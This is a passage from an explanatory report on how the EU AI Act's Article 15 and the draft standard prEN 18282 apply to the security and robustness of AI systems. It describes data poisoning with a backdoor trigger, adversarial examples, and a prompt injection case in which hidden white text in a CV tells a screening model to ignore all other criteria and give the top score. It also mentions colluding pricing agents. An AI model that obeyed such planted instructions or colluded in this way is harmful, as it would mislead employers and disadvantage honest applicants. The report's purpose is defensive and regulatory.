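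An example in the draft also helps to decide when a flag is reliable enough to count against a claim of anonymity. A company's data allow someone to infer salaries, but the inference is right for only one employee and nobody can tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. By the same reasoning, a flag that is right 89% of the time would weigh heavily against such a claim, while one that is right 7% of the time might not. The same attack on the same model produced both figures, so a developer needs to consider whom an attacker would realistically test.

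The developer can also compare the model with a version trained without one person's record, to distinguish what the model reveals about that person from what it has learned about people in general. If both versions support the same conclusion about the person, such as a high risk of skin cancer at a certain age, the conclusion comes from the other patients' records and is not evidence against the model's anonymity. This comparison suits small models best, because training a large language model a second time to check one person's record would be far too expensive.

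Anonymous information can also become personal data again. Under the draft, this happens when the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. A hospital can withdraw a classifier that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model file it has published.

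## What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to make it accurate, robust and secure against attack. Its five paragraphs set no numerical requirements, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on the share of attacks that may succeed. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's provisions on robustness are still not specific enough and that it is uncertain how much detail the standards will add. For now, providers have to work out their duties from Article 15, the articles around it and recitals 74 to 76.

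### Accuracy and consistent performance

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

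The Act does not define accuracy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the annex on technical documentation calls for at least the overall accuracy for the intended purpose and the accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used. The provider chooses the accuracy metric. This choice also affects how robust the system looks, because researchers often measure robustness as the accuracy a model loses when its inputs change.

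Suppose a tester gives the mole classifier 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show melanomas. It recognises 45 of the melanomas and 905 of the 950 harmless moles, an accuracy of 95%. An attacker then alters the melanoma pictures, and the classifier recognises only 10 of them. Accuracy falls only to 91.5%, although the share of melanomas caught drops from 90% to 20%. Nolte and colleagues call for research on such "robustness hacking" and want the standards to explain how to choose a metric.

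For some systems, no accuracy metric works well. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct and an accuracy figure means little.

The Act also does not define consistency. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric varies over time. If the classifier's accuracy in four successive months is 95%, 94%, 96% and 95%, the variance is 0.5. If it is 99%, 91%, 97% and 93%, the average is the same but the variance is 10. The Act sets no limit on this variance, and a system that performs consistently badly can also have a low one.

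A classifier that resisted every known attack on the day it was sold may be easy to fool two years later if it isn't updated, because attackers keep improving. If "throughout their lifecycle" applies to cybersecurity, as the paragraph's wording suggests, the provider has to keep testing and updating the system so that its security stays consistent.

### Robustness

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take "technical and organisational measures", which may include backups and fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to stop safely when an anomaly occurs or it operates outside predetermined limits. For example, the mole classifier might return no score for a blurred photograph and refer the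 patient to a dermatologist.

The paragraph has a rule for systems that continue to learn after their sale. Suppose a CV-sorting program learns from an employer's hiring decisions. It ranks graduates of one university highly, the employer hires more of them, and the new data strengthen the preference. The provider must eliminate the risk of such a feedback loop or reduce it as far as possible.

A model that no longer learns can have a similar problem if applicants discover what it rewards and rewrite their CVs, which makes its scores less accurate. The special rule does not cover this case, but Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to deal with it under the accuracy requirement in paragraph 1.

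Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most useful of the article's performance requirements for AI agents, since it does not depend on a single correct answer. But they find the Act's version too narrow. Backups and shutdown mechanisms help when a component fails, but do little about an agent that pursues its goal in a way its user never intended. The article's wording on interaction with other systems might still support a wider duty. For example, pricing programs at German petrol stations raised margins by colluding, and a backup would not prevent this because the failure comes from how the programs interact.

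### The duty to resist attacks

Paragraph 5 begins with a general duty for high-risk systems to be "resilient" against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

The rule for "AI specific vulnerabilities" is more detailed. The provider's solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Because "where appropriate" qualifies the whole list, a provider that trains its own model from scratch does not have to guard against tampered pre-trained components. Nolte and colleagues read the list as open-ended, so an attack that it omits, such as prompt injection, can still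 fall under the paragraph.

The Act does not define the five verbs. The table gives one plausible reading, using as examples the altered mole photographs and the bank loan files that a contractor's employee falsified.

| Verb | Altered mole photographs | Falsified loan files |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept photographs only from a sealed camera | Limit who can edit the files |
| Detect | Look for repeated, nearly identical pictures of one mole | Look for odd details shared by files with the same outcome |
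| Respond to | Stop automatic scoring and ask a dermatologist | Stop using the model to approve loans |
| Resolve | Retrain the model and recheck past claims | Remove the false files, retrain and review past loans |
| Control for | Require a second test before paying large claims | Limit the loans the model can approve alone |

"Control for" is the least clear of the five. It probably means limiting the damage from any remaining attacks. The European Commission's online summary of Article 15 mentions only measures to prevent attacks. The Commission warns that its summaries are not binding, and a provider that relied on this one would overlook what it must do after an attack gets through.

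Recital 76 mentions attacks on training data and trained models, as well as on the system's other digital assets and the computing infrastructure it runs on.

### A test for AI-specific vulnerabilities

The detailed rule applies only to AI-specific vulnerabilities, a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear if the AI model were replaced with a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by experts. They define a non-AI model as one that cannot infer how to get from an input to an output, because a person has specified every step.

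The test works well for clear cases. If a bank scored loans by fixed rules, it would have no training data to poison, so data poisoning is AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would be just as dangerous to that bank, so it is an ordinary vulnerability.

Other results depend on the imagined replacement. Suppose an applicant hides a list of qualifications in white text on a CV. The same trick would work on a simple program that counts keywords, so the vulnerability would not be AI-specific. If the expert's rules instead counted only diplomas that an employee had verified, the trick would fail, and the vulnerability would be AI-specific. For a chatbot, there may be no realistic replacement.

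The test can also split one attack into two vulnerabilities. If an intruder uses a stolen password to falsify training records, the password problem would remain after the replacement but the poisoning would not. The provider then has to treat the theft as an ordinary vulnerability and the false records as an AI-specific one. That seems sensible, since different people would probably have to fix them.

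How a borderline case is classified makes little difference in practice, because the general duty covers ordinary vulnerabilities too. The classification affects only whether the provider must consider all five kinds of measure, which a careful provider would do anyway.

### What "model flaws" covers

The last item on the list, "model flaws", is not an attack, and Nolte and colleagues note that the term has no established meaning in machine learning. A flaw in ordinary software is often a programmer's mistake, whereas adversarial examples exploit models that work as their developers built them. Nolte and colleagues propose limiting the term to flaws that make an AI-specific vulnerability exploitable.

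This reading keeps the cybersecurity paragraph from making the rest of the article redundant. If the paragraph covered every weakness of a model, a classifier that was less accurate on dark skin would breach it even if nobody had attacked the classifier. That problem falls under the accuracy requirement in paragraph 1 and the training data rules in Article 10.

The proposal is somewhat circular, though, because a flaw that lets someone exploit a vulnerability is hard to tell apart from the vulnerability itself. The term may be more useful as a catch-all for weaknesses that attackers could exploit in ways the list does not name, including weaknesses the provider finds first. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026), a study by engineers from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, uses a similar meaning. It records the risk as "exploitation of model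 flaws", which adds the attacker that the Act leaves out.

### How much security is enough

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty, which covers faults, is somewhat stricter. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over faults in its own product than over attacks.

The wording can also support the opposite conclusion. On this reading, plain "resilient" requires a system to reach some standard, while "as resilient as possible" requires only the best available effort, even if the result is weak. The early draft that Ludvigsen and colleagues quote used plain "resilient" for both robustness and security. The legislators later changed only the robustness paragraph, but that change alone does not show whether they meant to lower the standard for security.

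In practice the difference is probably small, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art when meeting any of these requirements. "As possible" must also have a limit, since a provider could always add one more backup.

Nolte and colleagues work out what "appropriate" security means from Articles 8 and 9. The risks to consider are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the provider must identify in its risk management system. The "relevant circumstances" are any known or foreseeable ones that may affect the system's security. The provider does not have to remove all risk, but the remaining risk must be acceptable.

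The provider therefore has to consider separately whether its defences are adequate and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A product may be too dangerous to sell even with the best defences available, as might be the case for a chatbot that gives medical advice. A provider whose remaining risk seems acceptable may still fall short if it ignored a cheap and well-known protection.

The risk assessment covers only risks to health, safety and rights. Someone who copies a CV-sorting program by collecting its answers may cost the provider a great deal of money without endangering any of these, so the theft would carry little weight in the assessment, even though paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks. It would carry more if the thief used the copy to find inputs that fool the original.

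The Act also leaves open who decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment software, assess their own products before sale. They have a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable, and an authority may not examine their reasoning until something has gone wrong.

### Organisational measures

Paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The difference is strange, because security depends heavily on organisational matters such as who may change the training data, who reads the warnings and who is on call at night. Nolte and colleagues point out that the GDPR and the NIS 2 Directive, an EU law on the security of important services, explicitly require organisational measures. They leave open whether the AI Act implies the same for providers.

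Article 26 is somewhat reassuring because it obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions. But when a hospital uses an AI system to classify skin moles, these measures cannot stop an employee of the developer from falsifying the system's training data.

There are better reasons to think that providers need organisational measures too. Paragraph 5 imposes a general duty to make the system resilient, without limiting the means. Recital 76 refers to "suitable measures, such as security controls", which need not be technical. And a provider could hardly respond to an attack and resolve it if nobody had the job of doing so. The omission of organisational measures looks more like careless drafting than an exemption.

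### Testing models and judging systems

Article 15 applies to the whole system, but most research on adversarial examples and poisoning tests models on their own. A published robust accuracy of 62%, for example, doesn't reflect the effect of a sealed camera that supplies the model's images or a dermatologist who reviews its output.

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including every model, followed by a combined judgment of the system. They infer this from the list in paragraph 5, which refers to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. Separate tests help to locate a weakness, but adding up their results can be misleading.

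Suppose a filter stops 90% of malicious CVs and the model behind it resists 90%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both. But if the wording that fools the filter also tends to fool the model, the share could be as high as 10%. Only testing the two together can show which figure is closer. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies make it difficult to judge the components in combination. Article 15 refers to systems throughout, which is a good reason to treat the test of the complete product as decisive.

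### An applicant who hides instructions in a CV

An applicant adds a line of white text to a CV with an instruction to ignore all other criteria and award the highest score. The employer's screening system reads the line, but a recruiter looking at the page would not see it.

Software that analyses applications or evaluates candidates is on the Annex III list, so the system will normally be high-risk. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), such a system typically extracts the text from the CV, converts it into a form it can compare with the job description, calculates a score and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final choice from the shortlist.

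The effect of the hidden line depends on how the system calculates the score. Some systems represent the CV and the job description as lists of numbers, u and v, and calculate their cosine similarity:

score = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The score is highest when both lists point in the same direction. The formula treats the hidden instruction as a few irrelevant words, so an applicant would do better to hide a copy of the job description. Other systems use a large language model to produce the score, and the model may follow the instruction.

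The case also depends on whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party", which no authority or court appears to have decided. The better view is that the applicant is unauthorised, because the employer gave permission to submit a CV, not to change how the system scores it. A company could argue that the invitation to send a CV authorised the applicant, so paragraph 5 does not apply. But adversarial examples often come from people who are allowed to submit inputs, such as the clinic that sends photographs to its insurer, so that reading would make much of the list in paragraph 5 pointless. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties" and does not mention authorisation.

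A provider would gain little by showing that paragraph 5 does not apply. The wrong score would probably then be an error arising from the system's "interaction with natural persons", which paragraph 4 covers, and the provider would have to make the system "as resilient as possible". Gardhouse and colleagues use "robustness" to include resistance to deliberate manipulation, contrary to the division that Nolte and colleagues draw between the two paragraphs.

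The provider must be able to show that it foresaw the trick and dealt with it appropriately. The main victims are other applicants, who may lose an interview to someone less qualified. A sensible defence is to give the model only the text a person would see on the page. The system could also compare the visible text with the file's full contents and send any CV with a discrepancy to a recruiter. Rejecting these CVs automatically would be unfair to applicants who had reused an old template without knowing what it contained.

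To test the defence, the provider could add hidden instructions to 500 CVs and compare their scores with those of the originals. If no score rises, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of such attacks would succeed, because (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year, 1% of them with hidden instructions, could then expect at most about one success a year.

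That estimate holds only if the test CVs resemble the real attacks. An applicant might write the instruction in small but visible type, which the defence would let through, and share the method online. The provider therefore needs to test visible instructions too, and repeat the tests as new tricks appear.

Many providers build on a language model from another company, which makes the evidence harder to collect. Punzi and colleagues stress that the provider of the screening system remains responsible for the finished product. The model's developer must give the provider some documentation, but only the authorities receive the fuller account of how the model was trained. The Act expects the companies to arrange by contract for any other information the provider needs, but a small software firm may have little bargaining power. If the developer updates the model, the provider should run the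 tests again, because a defence that worked with the old version may fail with the new one.

An employer might also paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials suggested that the system could screen applicants.

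### Documents, logs and the employer's duties

Article 15 is one of seven articles, Articles 9 to 15, that set the main requirements for high-risk systems. Schnitzer and colleagues broke these articles down into 87 requirements. Four engineers then sorted the requirements by whether they mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a process or a document.

| Article | Subject | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
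|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | Data | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | Logs | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 | Human oversight | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The engineers who classified the 87 requirements judged that only 27 mainly concern AI-specific risks. Schnitzer and colleagues infer from this that the Act leaves providers to identify most risks themselves. The engineers all worked at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements belonged in the AI-risk category, so a group of lawyers might have produced different figures.

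The provider of the screening system starts with the risk management that Article 9 requires. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and should record hidden instructions as a risk. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving deployers technical information, and hidden instructions are clearly such a risk.

The provider then describes its tests and security measures in the technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see. The system must also record events automatically. A useful log would show which version of the model scored each CV and whether the system found hidden text. Without such records, the provider could not tell which past scores to correct after discovering a new trick. The 2024 text of the Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six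 months. An employer that deletes them after six months may be unable to investigate a later complaint.

Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to also state the expected levels of robustness and cybersecurity, and to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower those levels. For instance, the provider might have to warn employers that the system is less reliable with scanned CVs, but it need not publish the exact wording that defeats its filter.

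The employer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks it discovers. Gardhouse and colleagues regard these duties as light, given how much deployers can influence an agent's behaviour. If an employer lets the screening system send emails, a hidden instruction can do far more than produce a wrong score. If the employer makes a substantial modification to the system, it may become a provider itself and take on the provider's duties.

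### Incidents and fines

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse information about how the system performs. If the provider finds that the system no longer complies, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. These duties help put the five verbs in paragraph 5 into practice, since a provider needs to look for attacks in order to respond to them.

The provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. Under the 2024 text, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

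A successful attack may not be a serious incident. Under this rule, a provider probably would not have to report an attack that gained one applicant an undeserved interview, but probably would have to report one in which hidden instructions caused the system to reject all applicants of a certain origin. Authorities that relied only on these reports would therefore learn about the most harmful attacks but miss the many small ones that might have served as warnings.

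A provider that breaches Article 15 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities must take the seriousness of the breach into account when setting a fine.

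The 2026 amendment changed who supervises some of these systems. Under recital 31 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The AI Office could therefore supervise a screening product that a large AI company built on its own model, while a national authority would still supervise a similar product from a small firm that licensed the model. An employer using either product would remain under national supervision if it was outside the AI company's group.

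### Turning the text into checks

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The Commission does not appear to have issued any on Article 15. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 help a company find out whether its system is high-risk, but not how secure the system must be.

Researchers have begun to fill the gap with checklists. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, divide the checks into controls, which examine how a company works, and tests, which examine what a system does. For Article 15, they list seven methods:

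- stress testing with extreme loads and unusual cases;
- monitoring for changes in the data;
- deliberately causing faults under realistic conditions;
- backup components;
- red teaming, in which testers attack the system;
- a way to hand control to a person;
- checking that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Red teaming is the only one of the seven checks that deals with attackers. Buscemi and colleagues group the checks by the seven principles of the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, so resistance to attack again comes under technical robustness. A company that used only this part of the list could miss a poisoned model, because testers who attack the finished product are unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger.

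Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to write a more detailed checklist for recruitment systems. It has 94 items and 488 questions covering Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation. One question about Article 15 is whether the provider has identified events at outside suppliers that could cause errors. As evidence, the provider might show how it tracks versions of the language model, what happens when the model is unavailable, and how it detects unusual scores.

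The checklist gives developers and compliance staff a common set of questions, but Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated it empirically. Like the other two studies, it sets no pass mark, so a provider could answer all 488 questions and still not know whether it is acceptable for one hidden instruction in 200 to succeed.

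## How the draft European standard turns the duty into measures and tests

EU product law usually leaves details such as pass marks to harmonised standards, and the Commission has asked for one on AI cybersecurity. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft European standard, prEN 18282, for public comment in May 2026. The draft arranges the attacks and the kinds of measure in Article 15(5) as a grid, and adds tests and records. The freely available parts contain no numerical limits.

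### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, in a request known as M/593, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), or C(2025) 3871, replaced M/593 with a request that matches the Act's final text and covers the same ten subjects.

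The cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5) and take account of the security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The standard therefore need not include a defence that has worked only in a laboratory.

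Experts in JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, write the drafts. Its Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not write the text. Once a draft is ready, the national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity only once that reference is published. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

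In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described the checklist it will use for this assessment. A standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the maker's competence or resources. The Commission applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It also ruled out the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for the planned standard on quality management, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in each.

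### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

Slides from the Council of the European Union give April 2025 as the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024, and in April 2025 Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the two bodies expected to finish in 2026. Two months later, the Commission's new request still set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away. The Council's slides give this second deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic but does not match the Commission's decision.

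The size of the committee may have slowed the work. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated debates about working methods, participation and governance. He sees a conflict between meeting the Act's timetable and producing sound standards that most participants can accept.

In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their standards work. These include fewer stages for key AI standards, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that a draft that passes the public enquiry vote can go straight to publication. Skipping the later formal vote saves time, but national standards bodies lose a chance to check how the drafters dealt with their comments.

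The first standard, EN 18286, has since completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption about resistance to attack.

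### What the draft contains

The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft of more than 50 pages, includes the table of contents, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. It gives only the headings of clauses 5 to 12, which set out the framework, measures, tests and records. A provider can therefore see which subjects these clauses cover but not how strict they are. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition of the full draft from €149.80.

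The clauses follow the order in which a provider might work:

- Clause 5 sets up the overall framework and its required outcomes.
- Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances, including where it operates and which assets need protection.
- Clause 7 covers the identification of vulnerabilities specific to AI.
- Clause 8 does the same for threats.
- Clause 9 concerns which risks are relevant and which the provider can accept.
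- Clause 10 covers the choice of measures.
- Clause 11 covers testing.
- Clause 12 covers documentation.

A vulnerability is a weakness, such as an upload page that accepts edited photographs of moles, and a threat is what someone might do with it, such as altering the pixels to deceive an insurer. The provider can add its findings on both to the risk management system that Article 9 of the AI Act already requires, so it does not need a second one.

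The draft standard defines risk in two ways. Its general definition, taken from the AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. Its definition of "cybersecurity risk", adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, covers loss or disruption caused by an incident. A note links this risk to harm "to an organization". But when an applicant tricks a CV-screening system, the main losers are the other applicants, and a provider who counted only harm to organisations would give them too little weight.

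The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the drafters may not have intended this narrow view. But the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly over the meaning of "risk", and could raise the same objection here.

### Five threats and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 combines the five items on the Act's list with the five verbs in the same paragraph of the Act. The table shows where CEN-CENELEC put each combination.

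| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |

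A further subclause, 10.6, covers threats to generative AI, including large language models. It has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure and is at most about a page long.

The draft's definitions help with two problems in Article 15(5). The Act does not explain what "control for" means, but the draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. The draft also allows organisational controls, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. The drafters put their list of organisational controls in an annex of recommendations, perhaps because the Commission wants requirements to concern products rather than companies.

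Some of the drafters' other definitions differ from the Act's wording.

| Term | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Also covers data that a finished system receives or retrieves |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components | Also covers parameters, architecture and the training process |
| Adversarial example | An input designed to make the model err | An input with a small change that causes very different, unwanted behaviour |
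| Confidentiality attack | Named but not defined | Includes extracting training data, parameters or hidden instructions |
| Model flaw | Named but not defined | A weakness in the model that someone exploits |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Instructions that an attacker types in or hides in data the system reads |

An email planted for an AI assistant to find would count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under the draft, so the assistant's provider should consult both 10.1 and 10.6. A long hidden instruction could also count as model evasion, which the drafters define as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. It would not count as an adversarial example, because the draft's definition of that term requires a small change.

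The definition of a model flaw is inconsistent. It describes a weakness that someone exploits, but according to a note, flaws exist whether or not anyone attacks. The note makes more sense, because a provider can hardly prevent an attack if it calls a weakness a flaw only after the attack has happened.

### Tests and assumptions about the attacker

Clause 11 has headings for tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks, and exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another heading covers composite and red-team testing, which can catch weaknesses that tests of single parts miss. CEN-CENELEC also included a subclause on "life cycle triggers", but the free sample does not list the triggers.

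One subclause on adversarial testing concerns the attacker's knowledge. Testers may have the model's parameters or see only its answers. Test results can differ greatly between the two cases, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' robust image model.

Suppose the provider of the mole classifier accepts that up to 5% of attacks may succeed. Testers who see only the classifier's output, "benign" or "suspicious", succeed in 3% of attempts, while testers with the model file succeed in 30%. The classifier therefore passes only if the provider assumes that attackers see nothing but the output. That assumption may be fair if the model runs only on the provider's own computers, but it would be too lenient if the provider had built the classifier on a model that anyone can download, because attackers could practise on the same model.

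Subclause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria, which determine whether a test result is good enough. A standard can set a limit itself or require each provider to choose and justify one. The free sample does not show which approach the drafters took. A provider that chooses its own limit should do so before the test, since almost any product can pass if its maker sets the limit after seeing the results.

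A limit also needs a minimum number of attempts. Suppose a provider wants fewer than 1% of attacks to succeed and passes any system that resists 100 in a row. If the attempts were independent, a system that fails 2% of the time would still pass about 13% of such tests (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 300 attempts, it would pass about 0.2% of the time.

### Data poisoning, from threat to written evidence

The bank whose loan files were falsified by a contractor's employee could use the draft's headings as follows. The measures and figures are illustrations, not requirements from the draft.

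The bank first lists its assets, which include 100,000 loan files and the contractor's editing software. The vulnerability it finds is that one person at the contractor can change a loan's outcome without anyone checking. The threat is a backdoor triggered by an invented job title. The bank then estimates how much it could lose on loans to people who later apply under that title, and decides the risk is too high to accept.

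It could prevent some fraud by requiring a second person to approve every changed outcome. It could look for the rest by comparing 2,000 randomly chosen files with the paper originals. This check has about an 87% chance of finding at least one false file if 100 of the 100,000 files are false, and about a 33% chance if only 20 are.

To test resistance to poisoning, the bank could train copies of its model on data with 20, 50 or 100 falsified files. It would then take applications that the normal model rejects, add the invented job title, and count how many each copy approves. If 20 falsified files are enough to create the backdoor, checking 2,000 files is too weak a defence. The bank would need to check about 14,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

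If the check finds a false file, the bank could suspend automatic approvals, clean the data and retrain the model. A cap on the loans the model can approve alone would limit any remaining losses.

Clause 12 has separate headings for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. A good record would show how many files the bank checked, how many did not match, which version of the model it tested and why it chose 14,000. An authority could then judge whether the check was adequate, which it could not do from a promise of "regular data quality reviews" in a policy document.

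### A required level of security or a process

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, which suggests that the standard could set a level of security. But the introduction leaves many decisions to the provider. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft offers no guarantee against every attack.

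The drafters justify this flexibility by saying that a measure's effectiveness depends on the system's data, design, scale and surroundings. They add that techniques are still developing and that some are not available for every kind of system. For example, certified robustness may be feasible for a small image classifier but not for a chatbot.

A single limit for all high-risk systems would also make little sense. One successful attack in 100 might be acceptable for an exam-scoring program that a teacher checks, but not for a device that controls a patient's treatment. In its request, the Commission permits specifications based on a process or method and asks for a range of solutions from which providers can choose.

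The risk is that two providers of the same product could reach opposite conclusions and both have the paperwork to support them. Suppose the makers of two mole classifiers both reject adversarial training because it would make ordinary diagnoses less accurate, and rely on a dermatologist's review instead. The dermatologist using the first product examines every picture closely, while the one using the second has a few seconds for each. The same written justification would be reasonable for the first product and weak for the second.

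*Lost in Vagueness*, the November 2025 paper on robustness in the AI Act, questioned how much detail the standards would add. The May 2026 draft concerns cybersecurity, so it does not answer that question for robustness. It gives providers a far more detailed list of things to consider about attacks than Article 15(5) does. Its freely available parts describe a process. Whether it also requires a particular level of security depends on the later clauses, especially "Required outcomes" and "Acceptance criteria".

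### Ordinary security outside the draft

The drafters left conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting passwords and servers, to existing standards. Repeating those standards would add little, but the general duty in Article 15(5) also covers ordinary vulnerabilities, and the Commission asked for a standard covering every element of that paragraph.

A provider could follow the whole draft and still have no presumption of conformity for its defences against a stolen administrator's password. The draft has no "normative references", which would make other standards part of its requirements. The provider would have to show separately that its ordinary security was adequate, and the Cyber Resilience Act offers one way to do so. The free sample of the draft does not include the annex that sets out which parts of the AI Act the draft aims to cover.

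### ETSI's baseline and the robustness draft

ETSI, the third European standards body, has already finished a standard on AI security. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), numbered EN 304 223, sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. It is not meant for academics who build and test systems only for research. The September 2025 version has 16 pages, less than a third as long as prEN 18282.

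The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, so following ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, particularly on cybersecurity. For now, the ETSI standard may be more useful to the owner of a shop's chatbot, which is not a high-risk system, or to a provider who wants a finished text to work from.

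JTC 21 covers accuracy and robustness in a separate draft, prEN 18229-2. In its request, the European Commission described accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The distinction matters for the mole classifier, which can have high overall accuracy and still miss melanomas. The robustness requirements must cover Article 15(4), which deals with errors and faults.

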